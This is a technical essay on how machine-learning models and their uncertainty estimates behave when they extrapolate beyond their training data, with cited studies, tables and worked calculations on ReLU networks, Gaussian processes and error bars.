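Too few test points are inside the hull for a fair comparison with full-size images or these atomic features, but problems with only a few inputs allow one. *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization* (2024) uses five inputs to predict the heat flow at which boiling stops cooling a surface effectively, an important limit in nuclear reactors. Of 2,458 test points, 2,307 were inside the hull of the training data and 151 were outside.

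| Model | Mean relative error inside | Mean relative error outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative model (variational autoencoder) | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 neural networks | 7.7% | 11.6% |

The gaps are about two and three times their standard errors, so they are probably real, though modest. The worst relative errors occurred inside the hull, where small misses on very small true values become large percentages. The generative model's mean absolute error was 64% larger outside the hull. This doesn't isolate the effect of the hull, because the largest absolute errors came from sparsely sampled conditions, and points outside the hull are more likely to fall in such regions.

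Askenazi, Lazar and Grinberg (2023), in *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science*, got a sharper separation, also in five dimensions. In five of six datasets, nearly all the large errors on materials held back from building the hull were outside it. They built the hull by keeping materials that the model predicted well and removing those it predicted badly, instead of using the hull of the training data. The result therefore shows that reliable regions exist and that a convex shape can enclose them. In the sixth dataset, on the band gaps of perovskites, the hull made no difference. They suspect that the band gap depends on features missing from the data.

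The hull is also easy to interpret when there are few inputs. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* gives the example of a model recommending treatment for a patient older than anyone in its training set. A doctor can act on a warning about the patient's age, but it is much harder to know what to do when a photograph is outside the hull in some combination of 3,072 pixel values.

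### Which meaning of extrapolation predicts error?

Distance from the training data predicts error best of the four meanings set out earlier, as long as the encoding suits the task. Pixel encodings often don't. Yousefzadeh notes that changing the background behind a cat can move an image far in pixel space without changing its correct label.

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that the encoding matters. The paper covers more than 700 tasks in which a whole group of materials, such as every compound containing a particular element, was left out of training. Most of the tasks proved easy, although all were out-of-distribution by design. One neural network achieved an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks that left out a single element (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing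 the average).

The tasks differed in how well the training data covered the test materials in the model's learned representation. When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of its compounds still fell in well-covered regions. When oxygen was left out, 87% of its compounds fell outside them. Predictions for those compounds had an R² close to 0, compared with above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds in covered regions. The percentages are rough because Li and colleagues measured density on a two-dimensional map of the representation, which can misplace points. Coverage also predicted whether more data would help. When a training set without hydrogen grew from 10,000 to a million materials, errors on hydrogen compounds became five times larger, while errors on well-covered groups kept falling.

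Density estimates, the practical substitute for the unobserved support, behave much like distance. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* that density has one advantage over the distance to a single training point, which is that a query next to one isolated outlier doesn't count as well covered. In their tests, low density generally went with large errors and unreliable uncertainty estimates.

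The logical sense of extrapolation explains why distance from the training data sometimes indicates error. Nearby training points are informative if the true function changes slowly in the chosen encoding, which is an assumption about the world. Knowing that a sine curve repeats makes even distant predictions safe, but if a function jumps, a model can fail right beside a training point. The logical definition gives no scale for the error, though, and distance gives only a relative one. According to the review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), the values of such density measures depend on the representation, and their relation to actual error depends on both the system and the model.

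## What do trained models predict beyond their data?

A model returns a prediction even for an input far from its training data, where the data don't determine the answer. The three continuations of the sine wave are among infinitely many, because adding any function that is zero at every training input leaves the fit unchanged. The model's inductive bias determines which one it predicts.

### A sine wave and a polynomial

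With noisy measurements, even functions that differ slightly at the training inputs can be impossible to separate. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare the sine with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. At 3π/2, the sine is −1 and the polynomial is −0.44. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

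Suppose one of two curves generated n measurements with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the curves over the training inputs. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no procedure using only these measurements can identify the right curve with a probability above

Φ(ε√n / 2σ)

whichever of the two it is, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This covers cross-validation and testing on held-out data from the same range. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.00145 if the inputs are spread evenly. With 50 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 52%, barely better than a coin flip. Reaching 95% takes about 51,000 measurements. So more data can eventually rule out this polynomial, but there is always a closer one. Ruling out the degree-15 version would take about 6 trillion measurements, and that polynomial is still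 wrong by 81 at 3π.

Aguilar and colleagues then trained several models on noiseless data from one of the two curves between −π and π, and tested them between π and 3π. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the true curve's mean absolute value, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%.

| Training curve | Model | Inputs | Error against sine, beyond π | Error against polynomial, beyond π |
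| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sine | Neural network | x | 156% | 101% |
| Polynomial | Neural network | x | 154% | 101% |
| Sine | Neural network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Polynomial | SINDy | x | over 9,999% | 0.0% |
| Sine | TimesFM | series values | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| Polynomial | TimesFM | series values | 9.5% | 99.8% |

The network had five hidden layers of 256 units, and its error inside the training range was below 1% in all three rows. When its input was x, its curve levelled off beyond π and matched neither function, whichever one it had trained on. Without noise, the training data were enough in principle to distinguish the two functions, but the network's predictions outside the training range barely changed.

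The other rows show how much the choice of model matters. SINDy, a method that searches for a short formula, continued the polynomial exactly. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued both curves roughly as a sine, which was wrong for the polynomial. The network that received sin x and cos x succeeded because those inputs build in the assumption that the curve repeats every 2π, so the same network would fail on the polynomial.

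### Trees and Gaussian processes

A regression tree splits the input space at thresholds, such as x = 3.9, and predicts the average training outcome in each resulting region, or leaf. Suppose a tree learns y = x² from inputs between −1 and 4, and its last leaf covers all x above 3.9. The average of x² between 3.9 and 4 is about 15.6, so the tree predicts 15.6 at x = 4, x = 10 and x = 1,000.

A random forest averages many trees, so its predictions are also flat beyond the data. *ForeCal* (2024) points out that a forest can't predict outside the range of the training outcomes. The paper uses forests to adjust probabilities, where staying between 0 and 1 is an advantage. Boosted trees add up a sequence of corrections and can predict outside the range of the training outcomes, but if each leaf predicts a constant, they also become flat far from the data.

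Some analysts deliberately choose a flat continuation. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) reports that models of insurance losses and fire risk often hold the prediction constant above the largest observed value of a climate variable. This is reasonable if the effect levels off, but if damage keeps rising with temperature, the model will underestimate it at the extreme temperatures that worry insurers.

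*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) replaces the constant in each leaf with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process has a default prediction, called the prior mean, and a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. Training points move the prediction away from the prior mean. If the kernel shrinks to zero with distance, this effect disappears far from the data and the prediction returns to the prior mean. With the common choice of a zero prior mean, a model of x² would eventually predict 0. Other kernels allow trends to continue, so how a Gaussian process extrapolates depends on its kernel.

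### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The unit is therefore off on one side of a hyperplane and linear on the other. Units in later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones. Together they divide the input space into regions, and within each region, where no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a single affine function:

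f(x) = Wx + b

With one input, this is a chain of straight segments, and a network with one hidden layer has at most one corner per hidden unit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 12 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. As the training set grew from 5 points to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12, and the error fell mainly because training put the corners in better places.

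Beyond the last training point, no data determine where the next corner should go. The outermost regions are also unbounded, because a finite number of hyperplanes can't enclose the whole input space, so the network's affine function in each of these regions continues forever.

Consider a ReLU network that fits x² closely between −1 and 4, and suppose it continues with the slope of the curve at the edge. That slope is 2 × 4 = 8, so the prediction beyond 4 is

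16 + 8(x − 4)

At x = 10 this gives 64, but the true value is 100. The error is (x − 4)², so it grows from 1 at x = 5 to 36 at x = 10 and 256 at x = 20. A validation set drawn from between −1 and 4 does not reveal this error. The tree's prediction of 15.6 at x = 10 is even further off, though the tree would do better than the network if the true curve levelled off at 16.

The edge slope can differ from 8 because the last segment of a trained network usually cuts slightly across the curve. There can also be corners outside the training range. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, give an example with six hidden units and the target y = 2x + 1. The training inputs ran from 0 to 1.98, and one unit switched on only above 2. Since it was off for every training input, training never changed it. During testing it switched on with its arbitrary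 initial weights, and the test error stayed higher than when all six units started inside the range, even though the target was a straight line.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, asked how soon a network becomes linear. A finite number of regions guarantees only that it happens eventually. They studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width and very small training steps. In this limit, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, training is equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel. For a direction v, they proved that as t grows,

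f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β·h

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the network's slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Ordinary finite networks became linear almost as soon as they left the training range. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to predictions outside it, R² was always above 0.99. The networks accordingly failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

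Researchers knew of such failures decades earlier. Xu and colleagues cite two 1992 papers, by Barnard and Wessels and by Haley and Soloway, in which networks failed to extrapolate simple polynomials. In 1998, Gary Marcus made a related argument about rules that should apply to any item, including items absent from training. The experiment with even numbers described earlier comes from that work.

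Linear targets are the exception. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network converges to a linear target everywhere as the training set grows, provided the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. Linear regression needs only d independent inputs to determine d coefficients, but a ReLU network can have a different slope in each direction, so it needs data in all of them. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, extrapolation errors became much larger, although the target was still linear. The same problem can occur in image collections where camels appear only in deserts, because some combinations of features are missing.

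### Smooth activations and normalisation

Many networks use smoother activation functions than ReLU, such as the sigmoid. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with 64 hidden units of various kinds. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, so a network made of them does too. Their sigmoid network flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the target's value of 9 at both edges of the training range.

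The trained network with GELU, a common choice in the transformer networks behind language models, grew on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on only one. Each unit computes z·Φ(z), which approaches z for large positive inputs and zero for large negative ones. The network had 34 units with positive input weights, which dominate on the right, and 30 with negative weights, which dominate on the left. Their contributions added up to slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 the network predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

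The same thing happened in 14 of 15 networks of different widths. In the other network, all the input weights were positive, so the left side did flatten. GELU networks generally have the same problem as ReLU networks far from the data. Between −6 and 6, however, this GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU or sigmoid network.

An activation function that resembles the target function can help. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with squared activations extrapolated a quadratic well, but a four-layer one did not, because each extra layer produces higher powers of the input.

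Layer normalisation is a more reliable way to change how a network extrapolates beyond its data. It rescales the activations in a layer so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a distant input moves ten times further out, the activations grow about tenfold, and the rescaling cancels the growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the network's output, averaged over random initialisations, bounded for every input. Without such a layer, this average output grows without limit for some training sets.

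Ziomek and colleagues also tested finite networks on protein structures. The models trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and made predictions for larger ones. On held-out small proteins, R² was between 0.58 and 0.61 for every model. On the large ones, it was 0.50 with layer normalisation, 0.31 without it and 0.27 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. Bounded predictions helped here, but the researchers acknowledge that such predictions would be wrong wherever a trend continues. For x², a bounded network must eventually do worse than the straight line.

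### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern with images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards the constant that minimises the average training loss, which they call the optimal constant solution. For squared error, this constant is the mean outcome. For x² between −1 and 4 it would be 4.33, far below the 64 of the straight-line continuation. For a classifier, the constant is the share of each class in the training data, so moving towards it makes the classifier less confident, whereas the usual concern is that classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

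The evidence comes from eight datasets, with shifts such as blurred faces, sketches of objects in place of photographs, and skin images from other countries. To measure each shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it separated them, the closer the original model's predictions tended to be to the constant. This held for convolutional networks and transformers and for three loss functions. The Amazon reviews dataset is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers made its shift larger by keeping only the reviews that the model misclassified, and models are often less confident on those anyway.

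Kang and colleagues explain the drift in two steps. First, the weight matrices of a trained network respond strongly only to the few directions that matter for the training data. The features of an unfamiliar input overlap less with those directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. For example, if a layer responds to 10 directions out of 512, a random feature vector keeps on average about 2% of its squared length. Second, once the signal is small, the output comes mostly from the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds to any input. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant.

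*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) supports the first step. It reports that out-of-distribution inputs tend to have features closer to the origin than in-distribution inputs do, even in a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

Some unfamiliar inputs don't cause this drift. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to cause errors, produced larger features than ordinary images and pushed predictions away from the constant. In a model that estimates age from faces, blur caused drift, but speckled "impulse" noise had the opposite effect and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model treated the rough texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can evidently still contain a strong version of a feature that the network uses.

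Drift towards a constant prediction can be useful if the constant is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues set up a ten-class task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always choosing the same label earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a model that predicts rewards should drift towards abstaining. Their reward-predicting model abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

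### Why some networks grow and others drift

The two findings mostly concern different kinds of shift, so they conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues move an input further and further out along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues mainly change an image's content while keeping its pixel values within their usual limits. Their theoretical analysis also assumes inputs of length at most 1.

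A ReLU network without biases can do both. For such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c:

f(cx) = c·f(x)

Suppose a network outputs 0.01 for a noisy image because the image's features barely overlap with the directions the network responds to. Multiplying every pixel value by 10,000 raises the output to 100. The first image illustrates drift and the second linear growth. Real images can't become 10,000 times brighter, but a regression model whose input is a price, a dose or a distance may well receive values far above its training range.

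Rocha and colleagues give a partly different explanation, attributing drift to high dimension, normalisation layers and classifier outputs that must be probabilities. Dimension probably matters. Ziomek and colleagues note that high-dimensional training inputs are usually almost at right angles to one another, which makes their condition for unbounded growth unlikely to hold. But normalisation and probability outputs can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking features in networks with no normalisation, and drift in regression models whose outputs weren't probabilities.

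To study unfamiliar images, Guo and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and compared images by their tangent features, which record how the output would change if each parameter changed slightly. Two images are similar in this sense if the same parameter changes affect both outputs. The change in a prediction over training is a sum of contributions from the training examples, each proportional to the example's similarity to the query.

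After training, the digits 0 to 4 formed separate clusters, but the digits 5 to 9 did not. Even the 7s, which can look like 1s, had no distinct cluster. This is unsurprising, because the network was never trained to separate 5 to 9. The evidence is also a two-dimensional map, which can misplace points. Still, the result shows that learning to distinguish some digits doesn't automatically produce features that distinguish the others. When a network trained on all ten handwritten digits was tested on printed ones, its accuracy was relatively high for 0 to 5 and 8 but poor for 6, 7 and 9.

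### Predicting across a phase transition

Phase transitions are a demanding test of extrapolation, because a material can behave very differently on the two sides of one. A magnet, for example, loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models on one side of each of five transitions and tested them on the other. They chose the models' settings using only data from the training side.

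The task is less hopeless than it sounds, because the sudden change often comes from a quantity that varies smoothly. In the simplest theory of a magnet, the free energy at temperature T and magnetisation m is

F = a(T − T_c)m² + bm⁴

where a and b are positive and T_c is the transition temperature. The magnet settles at the value of m that minimises F. Above T_c this is zero. Below T_c there are two minima, with m² = a(T_c − T)/2b, so magnetisation appears although the formula hasn't changed. A polynomial fitted to F above T_c can recover a, b and T_c, and the two minima below T_c then follow.

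The table gives the mean absolute error on the unseen side, as a percentage of the standard deviation of the true values there.

| System | Polynomial | Gaussian process | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heisenberg magnet (theory) | 7.8 | 5.5 | 28.8 |
| Two-component mixture (theory) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| Polaron, an electron coupled to a crystal's vibrations (simulation) | 3.5 | 2.3 | 39.5 |
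| Fluid heated from below (simulation) | 11.2 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Superconductor (experiment) | 11.9 | 5.4 | 23.1 |

All the models fitted the training side well, but on most of the systems the network extended the trend it had learned there. For the magnet and the mixture, it missed the two minima. Four other neural designs, including one with physical equations in its training objective, also failed to recover the unseen phase. The Gaussian processes succeeded because Wei and colleagues built their kernels step by step from simpler ones to suit the data, which kept the predictions from returning to a default value.

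The network had the lowest error for the heated fluid. On the unseen side of that transition, the fluid is still and its temperature profile does not depend on how strongly it is heated. The network's tanh units level off, so its predicted profile also hardly changed with heating and was close to the truth. But the network misplaced the onset of convection by 10.8%, compared with 5.0% for the polynomial and 2.1% for the Gaussian process.

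## Why is an error estimate itself an extrapolation?

The networks that missed the unseen phases in Wei and colleagues' experiments had fitted their training data well, so nothing in the fit revealed the failure. An error bar is supposed to warn of such failures. In Valdenegro-Toro's sine example, the band around the model's curve widens outside the training interval to show that predictions there are unreliable. But the training data contain no errors from outside the interval, so they can't determine how fast the band should widen, and the rate depends on the method used to compute the band.

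The general argument has four steps:

1. An error bar at an input x is a claim about the gap between the prediction f̂(x) and the true value f(x).
2. This gap, e(x) = f(x) − f̂(x), is itself a function of x, and it is unknown wherever f is unknown.
3. In high dimensions there are almost never any observations close to a new x, so nobody can check the gap there.
4. The error bar at x therefore rests on gaps observed at other inputs, plus an assumption about how they relate to the gap at x.

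If this is right, the error bar is an extrapolation for the same reason the prediction is. Lagerquist, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, who use machine learning to emulate calculations of atmospheric radiation, argue in *Machine-learned uncertainty quantification is not magic* that scientists generally recognise the problem for predictions but not for error bars. They call the uncertainty from out-of-sample data "fundamentally unresolvable". That is true if we have only the data, but an assumption can resolve it, such as that the sine curve repeats.

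Steps 1 and 2 are true by definition, but step 3 depends on geometry. In 100-dimensional standard Gaussian data, two random points are typically about 14 apart. Even with a million training points, the nearest to a typical new point is still about 10 away. *PINNferring the Hubble Function with Uncertainties* (2024) makes the same point about neural networks in cosmology: with enough dimensions, the data are so sparse that an apparent interpolation resembles an extrapolation. The paper imitates this in one dimension by leaving a wide gap in the training data. Two methods gave error bars of different widths in the gap. Penalising the network for violating a known differential equation also changed their width, although it added no measurements.

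Step 3 can fail if the data have few effective dimensions, as with the thousand sensors whose readings depend on only four underlying quantities.

*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) makes step 4 precise. The analyst first specifies an admissible set, which contains every combination of function and input distribution consistent with the available information. The best interval is the shortest one that contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − ε for every combination in the set. Enlarging the set can only widen the interval, and the analyst can't compute an interval without first choosing the set.

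Pfister and Bühlmann use a similar idea to measure extrapolation. Their score at x is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the data and assumptions allow, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. They advise caution when the score exceeds 1, because the ambiguity may then be larger than the noise. The score can be zero far from any observation if the assumptions determine the value there.

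### Average error, error at one input and error under shift

How much this argument matters depends on what the error bar claims. One possible claim is about average error on new cases from the same distribution. If a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 held-out images, its estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percentage points. The dimension doesn't appear in this formula, so the estimate is equally precise for one input variable or 150,528. All 1,000 images may lie outside the hull of the training data, but that doesn't matter, because new images are just as likely to lie outside it.

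A claim about error at one input is much harder to check. An average error of 5% could mean that every image has a 5% chance of being mislabelled, or that the classifier always fails on one image in 20 and never on the rest. To tell which is true for a particular image, we need held-out images that resemble it. For broad groups, we have enough of them. If 100 of the held-out images were taken at night, we can estimate a 5% error rate among them with a standard error of about 2.2 points. But each yes-or-no feature we require the images to share cuts the group roughly in half, so after ten features only about one of the original 1,000 images is left. For the same reason, no method can guarantee useful conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution.

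Haußmann and colleagues note that most UQ methods are calibrated only when the training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. They add that if a distribution shift changes the relationship between inputs and outcomes, the size of the change is typically unobservable.

If only the frequencies of the inputs change, we can estimate the new error by giving more weight to held-out cases that are more common in the new distribution than in the old one. This works badly in high dimensions. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the mean of one variable moves by 0.3 standard deviations. After reweighting, 1,000 held-out cases have an effective sample size of about 910. If the means of 100 variables each move by 0.3, the effective sample size falls to about 0.1, because hardly any of the cases resemble the new inputs in all 100 variables. For Gaussian inputs like these,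 n cases have an effective sample size of about n·e^(−s²), where s is the distance between the old and new means.

Uncertainty quantification in high dimensions is not always extrapolation when it estimates average error on the same distribution. Estimating error at one input is nearly always extrapolation when the data really do have many dimensions, because the estimate then needs an assumption that nearby observations can't check. Estimating error outside the support is always extrapolation, even in one dimension.

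### The cost of checking locally

Suppose we try to estimate e(x) from held-out data. Each held-out case gives a residual, y − f̂(x), which equals e(x) plus noise. Estimating e is therefore an ordinary regression problem with the same inputs as the original one. If we could solve it, we could improve the prediction by adding the estimate of e(x) to it. For an error bar we need only the size of e(x), but that is also an unknown function of all the inputs.

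Assume we know only that e is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, derived the best rate that any method can achieve over such a class. For functions with p derivatives, the squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2p/(2p+d)). The Lipschitz case corresponds to p = 1, which gives

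n^(−2/(2+d))

Halving the squared error therefore takes 2^(1+d/2) times as much data. That is 2.8 times as much for d = 1, 64 times for d = 10 and about 2 × 10^15 times for d = 100.

Local averaging shows where the 2^51 comes from. Suppose we estimate e(x) by averaging all residuals within distance h of x. Variation in e within that ball contributes a squared error proportional to h², and noise contributes a squared error inversely proportional to the number of points in the ball. To halve the first part, we must divide h by √2, which in 100 dimensions shrinks the ball's volume by a factor of 2^50. To halve the second, we need twice as many points in this smaller ball, which requires about 2^51 times as many points overall.

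Stronger assumptions make the task easier. If e has ten well-behaved derivatives, halving the squared error in 100 dimensions takes only 64 times as much data. But sparse data can't confirm that e is so smooth, and the formula leaves out a constant that may depend on d. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues point out in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) that bounds of this kind guarantee a small fixed error only if the sample grows exponentially with d. They consider this unrealistic for modern machine learning, where d is typically at least 100 and n is between 10^4 and 10^8.

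An alternative is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors on held-out data. *Position* describes such methods and notes that they can detect systematic errors that other methods miss. But the second model takes the same inputs as the first, so its predictions extrapolate too.

An error estimate can still work if the errors follow a simpler pattern than the outcomes. In Zeni and colleagues' study of atomic forces, for example, errors rose as the training data became sparser. Average error as a function of data density is a curve in one variable, so a moderate number of held-out cases can be enough to estimate it. But individual errors in that study still varied considerably around the average for their density. Below the lowest density in the held-out data, the curve itself is an extrapolation.

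### A Gaussian process in 100 dimensions

In a Gaussian process we can calculate exactly how the assumptions produce the error bar. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs before we see any data. After noise-free observations at training inputs X, the variance at a new input x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x)

This standard formula appears in the course material *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes*. The first term is the prior variance. The second is the amount by which the data reduce it, which depends on the covariances between x and the training inputs, k(x, X), and among the training inputs, K(X, X). The observed outcomes do not appear in the formula, so once we have chosen the kernel, the error bar is the same whether the predictions are good or bad.

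A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

where the length-scale ℓ sets how far the influence of an observation reaches. The prior variance is 1.

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in d = 100 dimensions and the length-scale is ℓ = 1. The squared distance between two inputs is typically about 200, so their covariance is about e^(−100), or 4 × 10^(−44). A million training points reduce the variance at a new input by only about 10^(−29) on average, so almost everywhere the error bar stays at its prior width and the prediction at the prior mean. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) shows the same behavior in one dimension many length-scales away from the data, and here nearly every new input is that far away.

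A longer length-scale changes the result completely. Standard Gaussian inputs have a squared length close to d, so |x − x′|² is about 2d − 2x·x′. Writing μ for d/ℓ², we can expand the kernel as

k(x, x′) ≈ Σ e^(−μ) (μ^j / j!) (x·x′/d)^j, summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

The j-th term corresponds to a random polynomial of degree j. At x = x′ the last factor is about 1, so degree j accounts for a share e^(−μ)μ^j/j! of the prior variance. If ℓ = √d, then μ = 1 and the shares are e^(−1)/j!, which gives 0.37 each for the constant and linear parts, 0.18 for the quadratic part and 0.06 for the cubic part.

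Each successive part takes more data to learn. With 100 inputs, the linear part has 100 coefficients, the quadratic part about 5,000 and the cubic part about 170,000. When n is well below d, the data determine only the constant, which leaves a variance of 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. When n is between d and d², the data also determine the linear part, and when n is between d² and d³, they determine the quadratic part as well. The table gives the remaining variance for three length-scales.

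| Training points (d = 100) | Parts learned | ℓ = 5 | ℓ = 10 (= √d) | ℓ = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well below 100 | Constant | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Between 100 and 10,000 | Up to linear | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Between 10,000 and 1 million | Up to quadratic | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

With the same few thousand training inputs, changing ℓ from 5 to 20 cuts the variance from 0.91 to 0.03, which makes the error bar about six times narrower.

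The results of Ghorbani and colleagues support this calculation. They studied kernel ridge regression, whose predictions coincide with those of a Gaussian process, with kernels that are unaffected by rotating the inputs. The inputs were spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d, close to where standard Gaussian inputs lie. If n is well above d^j and well below d^(j+1), the method learns only the part of the target with degree up to j. No other method based on such a kernel can do better. Averaging the resulting error over functions drawn from the prior gives the variances in the table. The theorem describes the limit of large d, so at d = 100 the changes between rows are gradual.

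Now suppose we have 50,000 training points and use ℓ = 10, which gives a variance of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.28. If the true function is linear, the actual error is close to zero and the error bar is much too wide. If the true function is instead x₁³ − 3x₁, scaled to have variance 1, the error bar is the same, but the function has no constant, linear or quadratic part, so the model learns almost nothing about it. The typical error is then about 1, and the 95% intervals contain the truth for only about half of new inputs.

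In practice, people usually choose the length-scale that best explains the training outcomes, so the error bars do depend on those outcomes. This could fix the cubic example. With ℓ = 10, a function with no constant, linear or quadratic part would be very improbable, so this method would select a shorter length-scale, which gives wider error bars. But a single length-scale for the whole input space mostly adjusts the average width of the error bars, and we could already measure the average error on held-out data. It doesn't show which inputs have the large errors.

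A better assumption about the function can help much more than a better length-scale. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a target that is the response of one neuron, so it depends on only one direction in the input space. A one-neuron network trained by gradient descent can learn it from a sample whose size is roughly proportional to d ln d. The kernel methods they studied have a substantial error even when n is a large power of d.

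Error bars for neural networks depend on similar choices. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, approximate the epistemic variance of a prediction as

gᵀΣg

where g measures how the prediction responds to small changes in the network's parameters, and Σ is an assumed covariance matrix for those parameters. They trained one classifier on posts from 20 newsgroups and then estimated Σ from different subsets of the posts. When they used posts about computing, uncertainty was lowest for computing posts and highest for those from the "talk" discussion groups, compared with an estimate from all the data. When they used the "talk" posts, the order was reversed. The relative uncertainty of the "talk" posts was 1.88 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, although the classifier and its predictions were the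 same.

### Spread and bias

Many UQ methods train or sample several models and use the spread of their predictions as the error bar. *Position* argues that this spread omits bias, the gap between the models' average prediction and the truth. If all the models make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the error bar is narrow.

The paper illustrates this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble of neural networks smoothed over the oscillations, yet the spread of its predictions stayed low there. The networks also estimated the noise, but their estimates included their own prediction errors. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the squared residuals average 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, so a network would learn a noise level of about 0.51.

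*Position* recommends treating the spread as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove. That is sensible when bias is likely, but it isn't a strict bound. In the linear example above, the Gaussian process's spread was far larger than its actual error.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proved a related theorem about classifiers with two possible labels, 0 and 1. For each input, the models give a distribution Ψ of probabilities that the label is 1. Hoarau calls the classifier epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the label is 1 as often as the mean of that distribution implies:

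P(Y = 1 | Π(X) = Ψ) = mean of Ψ

Here Π(X) is the classifier's distribution for input X. According to the theorem, if the classifier is epistemically calibrated, the spread of Π(X) adds no information about the label beyond its mean.

Suppose the models' probabilities average 70% for two groups of images, but range from 69% to 71% in one group and from 40% to 100% in the other. If the classifier is epistemically calibrated, the label is 1 for 70% of the images in both groups, so knowing the spread doesn't improve the forecast. Hoarau concludes that such a classifier can't encode its own bias in its spread.

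This follows almost directly from the definition. Let m be the mean of Ψ and r the actual frequency of label 1 among inputs that receive Ψ. The average squared gap between the models' probabilities and r is

(r − m)² + Var(Ψ)

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the squared spread. Epistemic calibration requires r = m. Under the assumption that this holds, the bias is zero, so there is none for the spread to encode.

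The theorem also defines bias as an average over all inputs that receive the same distribution, while *Position* defines it at each input. Suppose the wide-spread group contains equal numbers of images whose true probabilities are 40% and 100%, while every image in the narrow-spread group has a true probability of 70%. The classifier is still epistemically calibrated, but its mean is wrong by 30 points for every image in the wide-spread group and correct for every image in the narrow-spread group. The spread can therefore indicate the size of the errors at individual inputs, but not their direction.

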